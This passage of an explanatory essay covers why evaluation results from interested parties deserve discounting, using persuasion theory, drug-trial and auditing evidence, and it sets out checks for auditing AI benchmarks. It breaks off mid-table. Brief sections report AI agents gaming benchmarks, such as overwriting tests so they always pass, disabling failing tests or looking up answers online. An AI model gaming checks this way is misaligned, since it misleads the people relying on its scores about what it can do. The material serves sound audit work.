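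Readers usually have to take much of a reported score on trust, so it is reasonable to give the score less weight when the tool's maker has a stake in the result. That stake doesn't show that the score is false. Similarly, if a witness who says a car was speeding is suing the driver, the lawsuit doesn't show that the car was travelling slowly, but it does make the testimony weaker evidence. The maker's identity matters less as more of the evaluation becomes public, and it hardly matters if a reader can rerun the test on the same data under any definition.

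### A truthful test designed to sell

A test's designer can gain a great deal from choosing the test, even when the designer reports the result honestly and buyers know who designed it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. Some people defend a maker's result on the grounds of honesty and disclosure, but the same reasoning applies to a supplier who chooses how to test its own product and reports the full result to buyers.

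Suppose 30% of products are good, and buyers will buy a product only if they are at least 50% confident it is good. Without a test, the supplier sells nothing. With a perfect test, it sells the 30% that are good. But it sells the most with a test that passes every good product and three-sevenths of the bad ones.

| | Good products | Bad products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
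| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Half of the products that pass are good, which is just enough to persuade buyers, so the supplier sells 60% of its products. Buyers are right to buy even though they know that only 30% of all products are good and that the supplier designed the test to maximise sales. If the supplier let through one more bad product in every 100, only 30 of the 61 that passed (49%) would be good, and sales would fall to zero.

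The buyers' beliefs remain correct on average. They are certain that the 40 failed products are bad and 50% confident that each of the other 60 is good, which averages to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the true share of good products. The supplier has only arranged for as many products as possible to exactly meet the buyers' cut-off.

To see how the cut-off matters, let p be the share of good products, t the confidence that buyers require and q the share of bad products that pass. The test's PPV has to be at least t:

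p / (p + (1 − p) × q) ≥ t

The supplier wants q as large as possible, which gives:

q = p × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − p)), and share sold = p / t

If buyers insist on 75% confidence that a product that passes is good, the supplier can pass only one bad product in seven, and it sells 40% of its products. At 90% confidence, it sells 33%. More demanding buyers therefore get a more informative test.

Buyers who accept a 50% chance that a product is good gain nothing from the test. If they buy nothing, they are right about the 70 bad products. If they follow the test, they are right about all 30 good products but only 40 of the bad ones, which is again 70. The supplier gets all the benefit, even though its test has a sensitivity of 100% and nobody has lied.

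### What the model assumes

In this model, the supplier chooses the test before knowing how the product will do, and can make the test as lenient as it likes. Buyers know exactly how lenient the test is, share the supplier's starting estimate of 30%, and have no other information. The supplier then reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think truthful reporting is a reasonable assumption where the design is public and results are hard to suppress, as when a drug company has to register a trial before enrolling patients.

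Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) lets the two sides start from different beliefs. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a sender who can secretly swap one test for another as long as the overall distribution of grades stays the same. This doesn't help a supplier that cares only about sales, because 60% of products pass either way. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) derives the original outcome without assuming that the sender commits in advance.

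For evaluation tools, the least realistic assumption is that buyers know how lenient the test is. Hospitals that trusted Epic's AUROC did not know how much it depended on billing codes. If buyers wrongly believed that the test was perfect, the supplier could pass all 100 products and sell every one. The 60% limit therefore applies only to well-informed, rational buyers, and a supplier can gain more from others.

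The model shows that discounting a result can be justified even when no one has been dishonest, but not how often suppliers design tests this way. Economists have tested the theory in laboratories, though *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse".

### Why silence can give a seller away

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who must tell the truth but may leave things out. They found that sceptical buyers can lead these sellers to disclose everything, which economists call unravelling.

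Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, then every seller with a 6 or better will prove it. Buyers now know that the silent sellers have between 1 and 5, an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 prove theirs too. The average among the silent sellers falls to 2, so sellers with a 3 do the same, and then sellers with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to prove their quality, so buyers can infer that any seller who stays silent has a 1.

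If unravelling worked perfectly, readers could correct for selective reporting in company announcements by treating every missing score as a bad one. But unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, and readers seldom know which tests a developer ran. The information must also be easy to prove, and buyers must be suspicious enough when a seller doesn't disclose it.

A supplier that designs the test keeps an advantage even if unravelling is perfect. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers already know how good their products are, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's supplier decides how much anyone will find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the supplier hide a result doesn't change their outcome, provided that buyers know which test it ran and can verify any result it discloses. Buyers would treat silence as a fail, so the supplier gains nothing by hiding one, but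 it still sells 60% because the test was lenient. Suspicious readers can push a company to publish the results it has, but not to run a stricter test.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the longest record of comparing results from interested parties with results from others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often than those of other studies did.

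If sponsorship caused the whole difference, about 21% of the sponsors' favourable results (1 − 1/1.27) would not have been favourable with other funding, with a confidence interval of 15% to 27%. That is a reason to give sponsored results less weight, though most of the favourable ones would still have been favourable.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is too strong, because nobody assigned the funding at random. Companies may fund the drugs most likely to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The review also gives little information about how much larger the effects were in sponsored studies. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes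 that 19 papers reported on this, but differed too much to combine.

Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. These checks include whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept them unaware of their treatment. A trial can pass them and still compare the company's drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival's. This supports the fourth premise, since a careful reader with a checklist could miss the choices that mattered.

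Trials that compare rival companies' drugs make it harder to argue that sponsors simply fund the better drug. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials comparing newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of them with company sponsorship. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts and asked two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The sponsor's drug was favoured in 27 of the 30. If each sponsor's drug had an even chance of winning, 27 or more wins would occur about once in 240,000 times.

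The same two drugs could trade places depending on who paid for the trial. Both can't be the better drug for the same patients at the same doses, so something about the trials or the reporting must have differed. Heres and colleagues went through the full reports looking for choices that could have helped the sponsor:

| Choice | What they found |
|---|---|
| Dose of the rival drug | Risperidone's maker tested it at 2–6 mg a day, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg, which brings more side effects and no extra benefit |
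| Upper limit on the dose | Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg |
| Patients | Reports seldom said whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to the older drug |
| Meaning of "no worse" | Some trials would accept a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its rival's effect |
| Statistics | One group corrected for making many comparisons in one study but not in a similar one |

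Most of these choices resemble the ones inside an evaluation tool. The dose cap is like a test setup that handicaps a competitor's model, and the 60% rule is a threshold. Heres and colleagues call most of the problems subtle and admit they have no proof that any of them affected a result. Companies might also have left the trials they lost unpublished. Either trial design or selective publication would support discounting the results, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

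Ignoring the sponsored trials would still have been wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 blinded studies and found olanzapine more effective than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. This is a consistent ranking, unlike the circular one in Heres and colleagues' title. Pooling can extract information from trials that seem to contradict one another, but it doesn't guarantee a fair answer, because the company that pays for the most trials has the most influence on the average.

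The bias found in drug studies probably runs in the same direction for benchmarks and hospital software, since the choices are so similar, but its size may differ. Regulators, registered plans and fairly standard methods leave drug companies less freedom than AI benchmark developers have. That is a reason to expect a larger bias in AI testing, but nobody has made a comparable count there.

### Reputation, and whose good opinion matters

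Makers and the evaluators they hire have reputations to protect, which could keep them honest. Epic's embarrassment over version 1 may help explain why its figures for version 2 held up when outsiders checked them.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how reputation can also work in the wrong direction. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their licences. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

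- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors reported 7%.

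The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more accurately under the new one, so the old results did not come from hiring bad auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see more accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues explain that under the old system an auditor could profit from "a reputation for leniency", because plants chose their own auditors. Concern for reputation encourages an evaluator to be accurate only if the people who rely on the results also choose the evaluator, or can find out when it is wrong. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were almost certainly not being paid for accurate results.

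This is the best evidence for the third premise, because plants were randomly assigned to the two groups, which rules out the possibility that the groups differed from the start. It applies most directly to outside evaluators who depend on the companies they assess, and less to a company that designs its own benchmark. The Gujarat auditors wrote down false numbers, whereas Epic chose a questionable definition and calculated correctly. The engineers could also check the auditors' numbers by measuring the smoke again, but measurement can't settle which definition of sepsis to use. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, the experiment can't show how much randomly assigning auditors or paying them centrally would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher fees with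 a side payment.

### Competitors and critics

Competition might help where reputation can't. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) extends the persuasion model to two sellers and one buyer. In one example, both products are good 49% of the time, neither is good 21% of the time, and each is the only good one 15% of the time. If both sellers prove that their products are good, the buyer picks one at random.

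Suppose one seller uses an honest test and the other considers a lenient one. A pass on a lenient test doesn't prove that the product is good, so when both products are good, which happens 49% of the time, the buyer will choose the honest seller's. The lenient seller would have made half of those sales with an honest test, so it loses 24.5 percentage points of sales. In return, it can sell some bad products when its rival's is also bad. If the buyer needs 50% confidence that a product is good, these extra sales can at most equal the 15% of cases in which only the lenient seller's product is good. Leniency loses more sales than it gains, so both sellers stay honest. If both products were good only 20% of the time, a lenient seller would lose just 10 points and would sell more overall.

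Competition therefore helps most when a seller expects its rivals to have good products too. But the buyer in this model can tell a strict test from a lenient one. The makers of schizophrenia drugs also competed fiercely, and their trials contradicted each other.

Rivals and critics, such as Cohere and the ACLU, have interests of their own, so the argument for discounting also applies to them. A reader who discounts Amazon's figures but accepts the ACLU's in full is taking sides. The two interests need not cancel out, though, and the truth need not lie halfway between the two sets of figures. Amazon and the ACLU used different thresholds, so averaging them would not give a useful answer. Results from opposed parties are most useful when they agree, because a critic who confirms a maker's figure, or a maker who concedes a critic's, had good reason to look for a different one.

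Makers also reply, correctly, that they know their products best. This knowledge can improve a test, as when Epic warned the outside researchers about version 2's earliest scores. But it also helps a maker find the definition or threshold that makes its product look best. In the persuasion model, the supplier gains from controlling the test even without special knowledge. A maker's expertise is therefore a good reason to listen to its explanation of its choices, but not to accept them unexplained.

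### When readers know about the conflict

Telling readers who made the tool and letting them adjust may not be enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this kind of disclosure can leave people worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some had to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average, after seeing them briefly from a distance. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and then suggest a value. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of the estimators paired with them knew this.

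| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

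Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by an average of $4 more. Cain suggests that some advisers expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, while others felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. The estimators did move further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, so their errors grew.

The advisers' private estimates may reflect unconscious bias. Advisers were paid extra if these estimates were accurate, yet those with a reason to exaggerate still privately valued the jars more highly, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

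Everyone in this experiment tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice partly corrected a natural mistake. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the errors grew because individual guesses were more scattered. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated house prices and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Both sides learned the true price after some rounds, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation for accuracy. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

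Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using the average advice from the original, and got similar results. He then added conditions that help explain them. People with no adviser were wrong by $11.65 on average, so estimators who distrusted their adviser had no better basis for a guess. Disclosure improved estimators' guesses when an unbiased adviser was also available. Disclosure could also do harm when the advice happened to be sound, because people discounted it anyway.

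A hospital reading a supplier's brochure is in much the same position as the estimators. It may know that the supplier tested its own product, but not whether to subtract 0.02 or 0.20 from the AUROC. Professional readers may do no better than students. Robertson cites an experiment in which physicians read summaries of studies of a new drug. Disclosing a conflict of interest had no significant effect on how likely they were to prescribe it.

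The other effects of disclosure are less likely to carry over to published scores. A company can't inflate a benchmark result as easily as a student can write down a higher number, at least if others can repeat the test. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that people may trust an adviser less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to comply, because they don't want to stand in the way of the adviser's interests. That pressure could arise in a sales meeting, but it is unlikely to affect someone reading a table of scores.

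Disclosure laws have had mixed results outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research showing that after Massachusetts required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors, prescriptions fell for both branded and generic drugs. A federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began paying more to fewer doctors.

All these disclosures revealed a motive, but people couldn't tell from them what the advice would have been without it. Similarly, when a company discloses only that its employees ran the test, readers have to guess how much to correct the result. They would learn more if the company published its model's sensitivity under three definitions of sepsis, because they could see how much the result depends on the definition.

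### How large the discount should be

The argument holds despite these objections, but it doesn't justify deducting a fixed amount from every maker's score. A deduction large enough to correct Epic's figures for version 1 would have badly understated version 2. A reader who knows only that a maker ran the test should be less certain of the result and think it more likely to be too high than too low. The drug trials suggest that most favourable results should still be believed after allowing for this, though it is only a guess that the same holds for AI benchmarks.

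How much to discount a result should depend on how much freedom the tool's maker had. If someone else fixed the definition, threshold and test cases in advance, and the maker had to publish whatever came out, the result deserves nearly full weight. If the maker chose everything after seeing the scores and published one number, the result may show little more than that the product does well on some reasonable test.

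Whether a discount matters also depends on the decision the reader has to make. Suppose a hospital would adopt an alarm with an AUROC of at least 0.75. If the maker reports 0.90, even a large discount may not change the decision, but if it reports 0.76, a small one could reverse it. In the persuasion model, a supplier that knew the buyer's cut-off would want results just above it, which is a reason to be especially careful with such results.

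A flat discount would also discourage strict testing. If readers took the same amount off every company's score, a company that had tested its product strictly would lose as much as one that had searched for a favourable definition, and would have no reason to be strict next time. Readers could reward strict companies by taking less off when a company shows how its product scores under other definitions. A company whose product does well under every reasonable definition could then gain by publishing all the results, and readers could fairly ask why its competitors had not.

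## How to audit an evaluation tool

When a company doesn't show how its product scores under other definitions, outsiders can sometimes find out for themselves. An auditor can test an evaluation tool much as the tool tests a product, by feeding it cases and checking the output. These seven checks cover most of the choices that could favour a maker.

| Check | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
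|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Saved outputs, labels and scoring rule | Wrong arithmetic, dropped cases | Wrong labels, a poor definition |
| Rerun under other choices | Scores and times for each case, and the records behind the labels | A conclusion that depends on one choice | Choices nobody thought to vary |
| Feed in known answers | A working copy of the tool | High scores for doing nothing, blindness to faults | Faults the auditor didn't think to plant |
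| Relabel a sample | Original records and qualified reviewers | Wrong labels, lenient graders | Mistakes the reviewers share with the tool |
| Compare own and others' questions | Every model's result on each question, and who wrote it | A model's advantage on its maker's questions | A slant in the whole benchmark |
| Swap the grader | Saved answers and marking instructions | A score that depends on the grader | Tastes that all the graders share |
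| Use several laboratories | The product itself | Undisclosed settings, one laboratory's errors | Errors in a tool they all use |

### Recompute the score

An auditor should count the saved outputs before checking any of them. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 84% of a benchmark's 500 tasks. The saved outputs show 378 successes, 72 failures and 50 tasks that ran out of time. The company left out those 50 and calculated its score as 378 out of 450. If they count as failures, the score is 378 out of 500, or 76%.

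The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep complete logs for both the model and the grader, along with the model version, the company serving it, the exact code version and all the settings. Without these details, an auditor can check the arithmetic but can't repeat the run.

Logs can also reveal successes that the model didn't earn. The Network warns that models sometimes look up a benchmark's answers online or disable a test that their code is failing.

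If the company ran each task several times, an auditor can also use the logs to check how reliable the model is. One model might solve the same 70 tasks out of 100 on every run, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both average 70%, but the first solves 70 tasks on all five of five runs, and the second only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing AI, argues that users can plan around consistent failures but not unpredictable ones. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times when they tested 14 models.

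### Rerun under other defensible choices

An auditor with data on each case can recalculate the result under every reasonable combination of choices and report how often the conclusion holds. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis.

Suppose a supplier says its alarm catches more sepsis cases than a rival's when both send the same number of alerts. The auditor tries three definitions of sepsis, two cut-offs for late alerts, two units of analysis and three alert limits, which makes 36 combinations.

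| Definition of sepsis | Combinations in which the supplier's alarm wins |
|---|---|
| Billing codes | 12 of 12 |
| Clinical criteria | 9 of 12 |
| Public-health surveillance criteria | 6 of 12 |
| Total | 27 of 36 (75%) |

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that the supplier's lead depends heavily on the definition. The 75% is not the probability that the supplier is right. If the auditor added a second billing-code definition, almost identical to the first, the alarm would win 39 of 48 combinations, or 81%, without any new evidence. An interested party could pad a grid this way, and a hostile auditor could fill one with options that no hospital would use. Auditors should publish the grid, with a reason for each option, before seeing any results.

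The *Testing and Evaluation Framework* for sepsis models from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) offers good options. It lists alternative metrics, including PPV at 90% sensitivity, and suggests measuring the time between an alert and antibiotics. It also suggests excluding patients who are already taking antibiotics, because ordinary metrics may overstate how well a model will perform when staff use it.

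A grid can be very small. *SemVerBench*, the test of software version rules described earlier, asked all 240 questions in two other wordings, and no model's accuracy moved by more than 4.2 percentage points. The large differences between models are therefore probably not due to wording, but the top two models were only 3.8 points apart, so wording could affect which one ranks first.

### Feed the tool known answers

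An auditor can also give the tool an input whose correct score is known. For example, random numbers should get an AUROC of 0.5 from a hospital tool. If they get 0.67, as they would with the unequal time windows described earlier, the tool is treating patients with and without sepsis differently.

A simulated model can have any quality the auditor wants. Suppose the auditor draws scores for healthy patients from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for septic patients from the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a septic and a healthy patient's scores then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the correct AUROC is:

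AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

With d = 1, this equals Φ(0.71), or 0.76. If the tool reports 0.85 for these scores, it has a fault, which the auditor has found without access to the supplier's model.

An auditor can plant faults to test whether the tool detects the problems that matter. If the auditor delays every alert by six hours and the score stays the same, the tool doesn't measure timing. The auditor can also do the opposite and submit the official solution to every task. If these solutions score 92%, then 8% of the tasks have faulty tests or can't be solved.

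The simplest test with a known answer is to run an agent that does nothing, which should normally score zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran such an agent on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent scored 38%, compared with 35% for one built on GPT-4o. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed, and the benchmark counts an unaltered booking database as success.

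The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful. On 100 such tasks, it could have handled 30 of the 62 possible requests and wrongly altered the booking in 33 of the 38 impossible ones. The idle agent would have handled none of the possible requests. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show this difference.

Zhu and colleagues used experience like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which asks two main questions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing score really indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the errors were very large:

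| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the tests with ones that always pass | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on that part understated by 28 points |

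OpenAI wrote SWE-Lancer, but the fault would have helped any company's agent that cheated. The OSWorld error lowered scores. These look like ordinary mistakes, and benchmark authors can fix them once someone points them out. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, and found that the test counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. Correcting this removed a 32.5-point overestimate.

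Even a sound test needs a baseline, because a score that looks respectable can be worse than giving the same answer every time. In *SemVerBench*, always answering "false" scores 57%. On one rule about how Python orders software versions, the six models scored between 60% and 84%, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 91%.

### Relabel a sample without seeing the tool's labels

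None of these tests shows whether the labels on real cases are right. To check them, qualified people have to judge a sample of the cases again without knowing what the tool decided or which product is under test. For example, a doctor could review 200 patients' charts under these conditions.

| | Doctor: sepsis | Doctor: no sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: sepsis | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Tool: no sepsis | 10 | 150 | 160 |
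| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. But most patients don't have sepsis, so a tool that never found any would have agreed with the doctor 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The tool and the doctor each label 20% of patients as septic. If they did so at random, they would agree on "sepsis" for 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2) and on "no sepsis" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), a chance agreement of 68%. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a tool that never finds sepsis gets 0.

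Kappa measures agreement and can't show which side is right. Experts also disagree with one another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 specialists classify 445 benchmarks and gave 46 of them to two reviewers. The average kappa was 0.52, using a version that assumes random answers would be spread evenly across the options. On a yes-or-no question, that means the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. An auditor should therefore use at least two reviewers, because the tool can hardly be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

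The sample must include cases that the tool labelled negative, and finding the ones it missed can take a lot of work. Suppose 1% of the patients labelled negative had sepsis. A random sample of 200 would contain about two missed cases, with a 13% chance of containing none. Reviewers can find more by oversampling suspicious cases, such as patients who received antibiotics, and then weight the results to reflect the whole hospital.

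Once the reviewers have measured the labeller's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct its totals. Suppose a model grader marks 80% of a model's answers as correct. According to human reviewers, it accepts 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). The 80% is a mixture of correct answers that it accepted and wrong answers that it let through:

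observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first model's corrected rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%. A second model with an observed rate of 70% has a corrected rate of 62%. The grader's mistakes shrank a gap of about 15 points to 10.

The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates for both models. If the grader came from the first model's maker and rejected only half of that model's wrong answers, the first model's true rate would be 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%, and its lead would be about 5 points. Reviewers should therefore measure the grader's error rates separately for each model. The correction also magnifies chance errors, and it fails if the grader's verdicts are random, because the denominator is then zero.

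### Test for an author's advantage

A model may score better on its own maker's questions because they suit it or because they are easy. Comparing its scores with those of other models can separate the two explanations. For example, if the makers of models A and B each contribute half of a benchmark, a third company's model C can be tested on both halves for comparison.

| | A's maker's questions | B's maker's questions | Difference |
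|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% | +6 |
| Model B | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| Model C | 72% | 70% | +2 |

C has no stake in either half, so its 2-point difference suggests that A's maker wrote slightly easier questions. Subtracting those 2 points from A's 6-point difference leaves A with a 4-point advantage on its maker's questions. B scored 4 points higher on its own maker's questions even though they were 2 points harder, so its advantage is 6 points. This method is called difference-in-differences. Without C, an auditor could calculate only the sum of the two advantages, 10 points, and couldn't tell how much of it came from each model.

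*SemVerBench* found no significant favouritism, but its test didn't adjust for how hard each family's questions were. Averaging the published scores by family helps make up for the missing adjustment.

| Model family | Own family's questions | The other two families' questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2 models) | 87.2% | 84.3% | +2.9 |
| GPT (3 models) | 81.5% | 73.8% | +7.7 |
| Gemini (1 model) | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

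If Gemini's questions were 14 points harder for every model, they would lower the Claude and GPT models' scores in the middle column, where Gemini's questions make up half the total. Both families would then appear to do 7 points better on their own questions, even without favouritism. Averaging the three families' differences largely cancels out difficulty, because each set of questions counts once as a family's own and half in each of the other two comparisons. The average is −1.1 points, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

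The sample is still small. With 60 of a family's own questions and 120 others, a gap has to be about 12 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take around 370 questions per family. A more efficient method is to fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, as NIST, the US standards agency, did with 22 AI models. An auditor could add a term for questions written by the AI model's own maker.

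Even a large study of this kind would miss a slant that affects the whole benchmark, such as a heavy emphasis on coding.

### Swap the grader

An auditor can test how much a score depends on the grader by having other graders mark the same answers. Suppose model X leads model Y by 8 points with a grader from X's maker, trails by 2 points with one from Y's maker, and leads by 3 points with one from a third company. The ranking depends on the grader, and the 10-point swing between the makers' graders may indicate self-preference in one or both.

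Averaging the three graders' marks would be a poor solution, since all three may reward long, confident answers. The International Network suggests using several graders and calculating how well they agree. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines a grader's marks on every answer with human marks on a few. If a grader's marks average 80% and people mark a random sample 3 points lower than the grader does, the estimate is 77%.

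A simple way to check a grader is to submit blank, irrelevant and deliberately wrong answers and see whether it accepts any of them. Zhu and colleagues found that a grader in WebArena, a test of how well AI agents use websites, accepted a blank reply as correct when the right response was that no answer existed.

### Send the same system to several laboratories

Medical laboratories regularly take part in proficiency testing. An organiser sends them all the same sample, and each reports a result without knowing what the others found. The organiser then calculates how far each laboratory is from an agreed value:

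z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) / allowed standard deviation

By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

The same approach could work for AI models. Suppose five laboratories test one model and report scores of 61%, 62%, 63%, 64% and 72%. The organiser set the allowed standard deviation at 3 points beforehand and now takes the median, 63%, as the agreed value. The last laboratory's score is 9 points higher, which gives it a z-score of 3. That laboratory might belong to the model's maker, or it might have found a better test setup than the others. The laboratories would next exchange settings and see whether the gap closes.

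Each laboratory should also repeat its own test. If each laboratory's scores vary by only 1 point from run to run but the laboratories differ by 10, luck can't be the main cause of the difference. Reuel and colleagues found that organisations' published scores often disagreed, but they usually lacked the settings needed to explain why.

Laboratories must report independently for an audit to work. The International Network advises evaluators to check in early trials that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, because the company running the model may have misconfigured it. This is sensible, but risky when the developer's score is in doubt. A laboratory that looks for bugs only after scoring below the developer will tend to find reasons to raise its own score, and will overlook bugs that made it too high. Laboratories can avoid this by looking equally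 hard for errors in both directions, or by finishing their checks before they see the developer's score.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST released the draft on which the Princeton researchers commented, *NIST AI 800-2*, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for developers, buyers and outside evaluators. As the Princeton comment summarises it, the draft asks evaluators to do the following:

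- define what they want to know and choose a benchmark that measures it
- design a test that allows fair comparisons and resembles real use, and record its settings
- check for bugs and track results
- report statistical uncertainty, and consider publishing results for each question as well as the average
- limit their claims to what the test supports

The draft also calls releasing full transcripts an emerging practice. An evaluator who followed all of this would give an auditor most of what they need for the first two checks. The Princeton researchers want more emphasis on repeated runs and small changes in wording, because a model with a higher average score can be less consistent.

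Bean and colleagues focus on construct validity, the extent to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. They recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure and measure nothing else, choose representative questions, and explain the limits of any reused material. They also recommend preparing for models having seen the questions, using statistics to compare models, studying the models' errors, and explaining why the benchmark is valid.

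Few benchmarks do all this. Of the 445 in the review, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The review covers papers from leading academic conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its percentages show that weak benchmarks are common even in peer-reviewed papers, but not whether interested parties build better or worse benchmarks than academics.

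The review also examines in detail GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The benchmark had original questions, independent checks of the answers and results from repeated runs. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school maths, but they would have added a secret set of questions, because models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind. They also object to treating a high score as proof of general logical reasoning.

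### Auditing one supplier's dashboard

A hypothetical supplier sells clinics an AI system that flags urgent messages from patients. According to its dashboard, the system caught 90% of one clinic's urgent messages last month, and it scored 85% on 400 test messages, compared with 79% for a competitor's system. The clinic hires an auditor.

| Check | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
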